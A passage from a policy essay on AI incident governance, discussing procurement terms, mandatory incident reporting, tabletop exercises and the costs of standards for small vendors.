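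Procurement terms are easier to enforce because the buyer can refuse to pay. A government could buy forecasting software only from vendors that announce model changes and keep records. It could also set rules for its own use of AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* calls for ways to quickly stop AI agents used in Australian government and restore the last safe state, which an agency can do only if its supplier makes it possible.

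Government buying can influence private buyers too. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel found that after Californian cities required green certification for their own new buildings, private developers there sought certification more often. Software suppliers might similarly offer every customer a feature they had to build for the government. A single hospital has much less bargaining power with a large AI provider than a government does, but a group of hospitals could negotiate the same terms together.

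Regulation binds companies that would ignore a request, and there is some evidence that requiring them to report problems reduces harm. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues estimated in 2011 that US state laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches had reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6%. That effect is modest, and people can respond to a stolen card number more easily than to a faulty model. Mandatory reporting also needs an authority that can use the reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

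Joint exercises can show whether any of these measures work. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident and may discover that nobody at the vendor has authority to replace a model with an older version at night. To find out whether the older version would work and how long the switch would take, they have to install it on a test system. Repeating the exercise a year later would show whether the organisations had become faster.

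CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI incidents with companies in 2024 and used the lessons to write an information-sharing guide that the Australian Signals Directorate now recommends. However, nobody appears to have published measurements of whether the companies now respond faster. NIST's planned community of organisations that handle AI incidents may also hold exercises, according to MeriTalk, and could publish such measurements.

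### Slow standards and small firms

Critics object that standards become outdated too quickly to be worth the effort. Nelson's timeline shows a 13-year gap between the 2012 and 2025 editions of NIST's incident-response guide. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who think that AI standards written today are "unlikely to be sufficient in a year". NIST reports that participants in a January 2026 workshop on the planned cybersecurity profile also discussed how stable the profile would remain.

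This is a strong objection to standards that prescribe a particular safeguard or test. Coordination standards should last longer, because organisations will need a version number, a contact and a record of changes whatever kind of model they use. These standards will still need some revision. An AI agent's behaviour can change when its tools or data change, even if the model stays the same, so a version notice for agents has to cover tools and data too.

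Standards can also favour large firms. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) points out that compliance costs fall harder on smaller ones. If meeting a standard costs €200,000 a year, a vendor with annual sales of €2 million spends 10% of its revenue on compliance, while a provider with sales of €1 billion spends 0.02%. Large companies can also afford to send more people to the committees that write standards. If small vendors leave the market as a result, more operators will depend on the remaining vendors, and a fault at one of those vendors will affect more operators.

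It makes more sense to base vendors' duties on how many critical services rely on their products than to exempt every small vendor, because a company with ten employees might supply eight electricity networks. Governments could help small vendors by providing free reporting software and paying for shared tests. A common format may even save these vendors money if it replaces the different questionnaires their customers now send.
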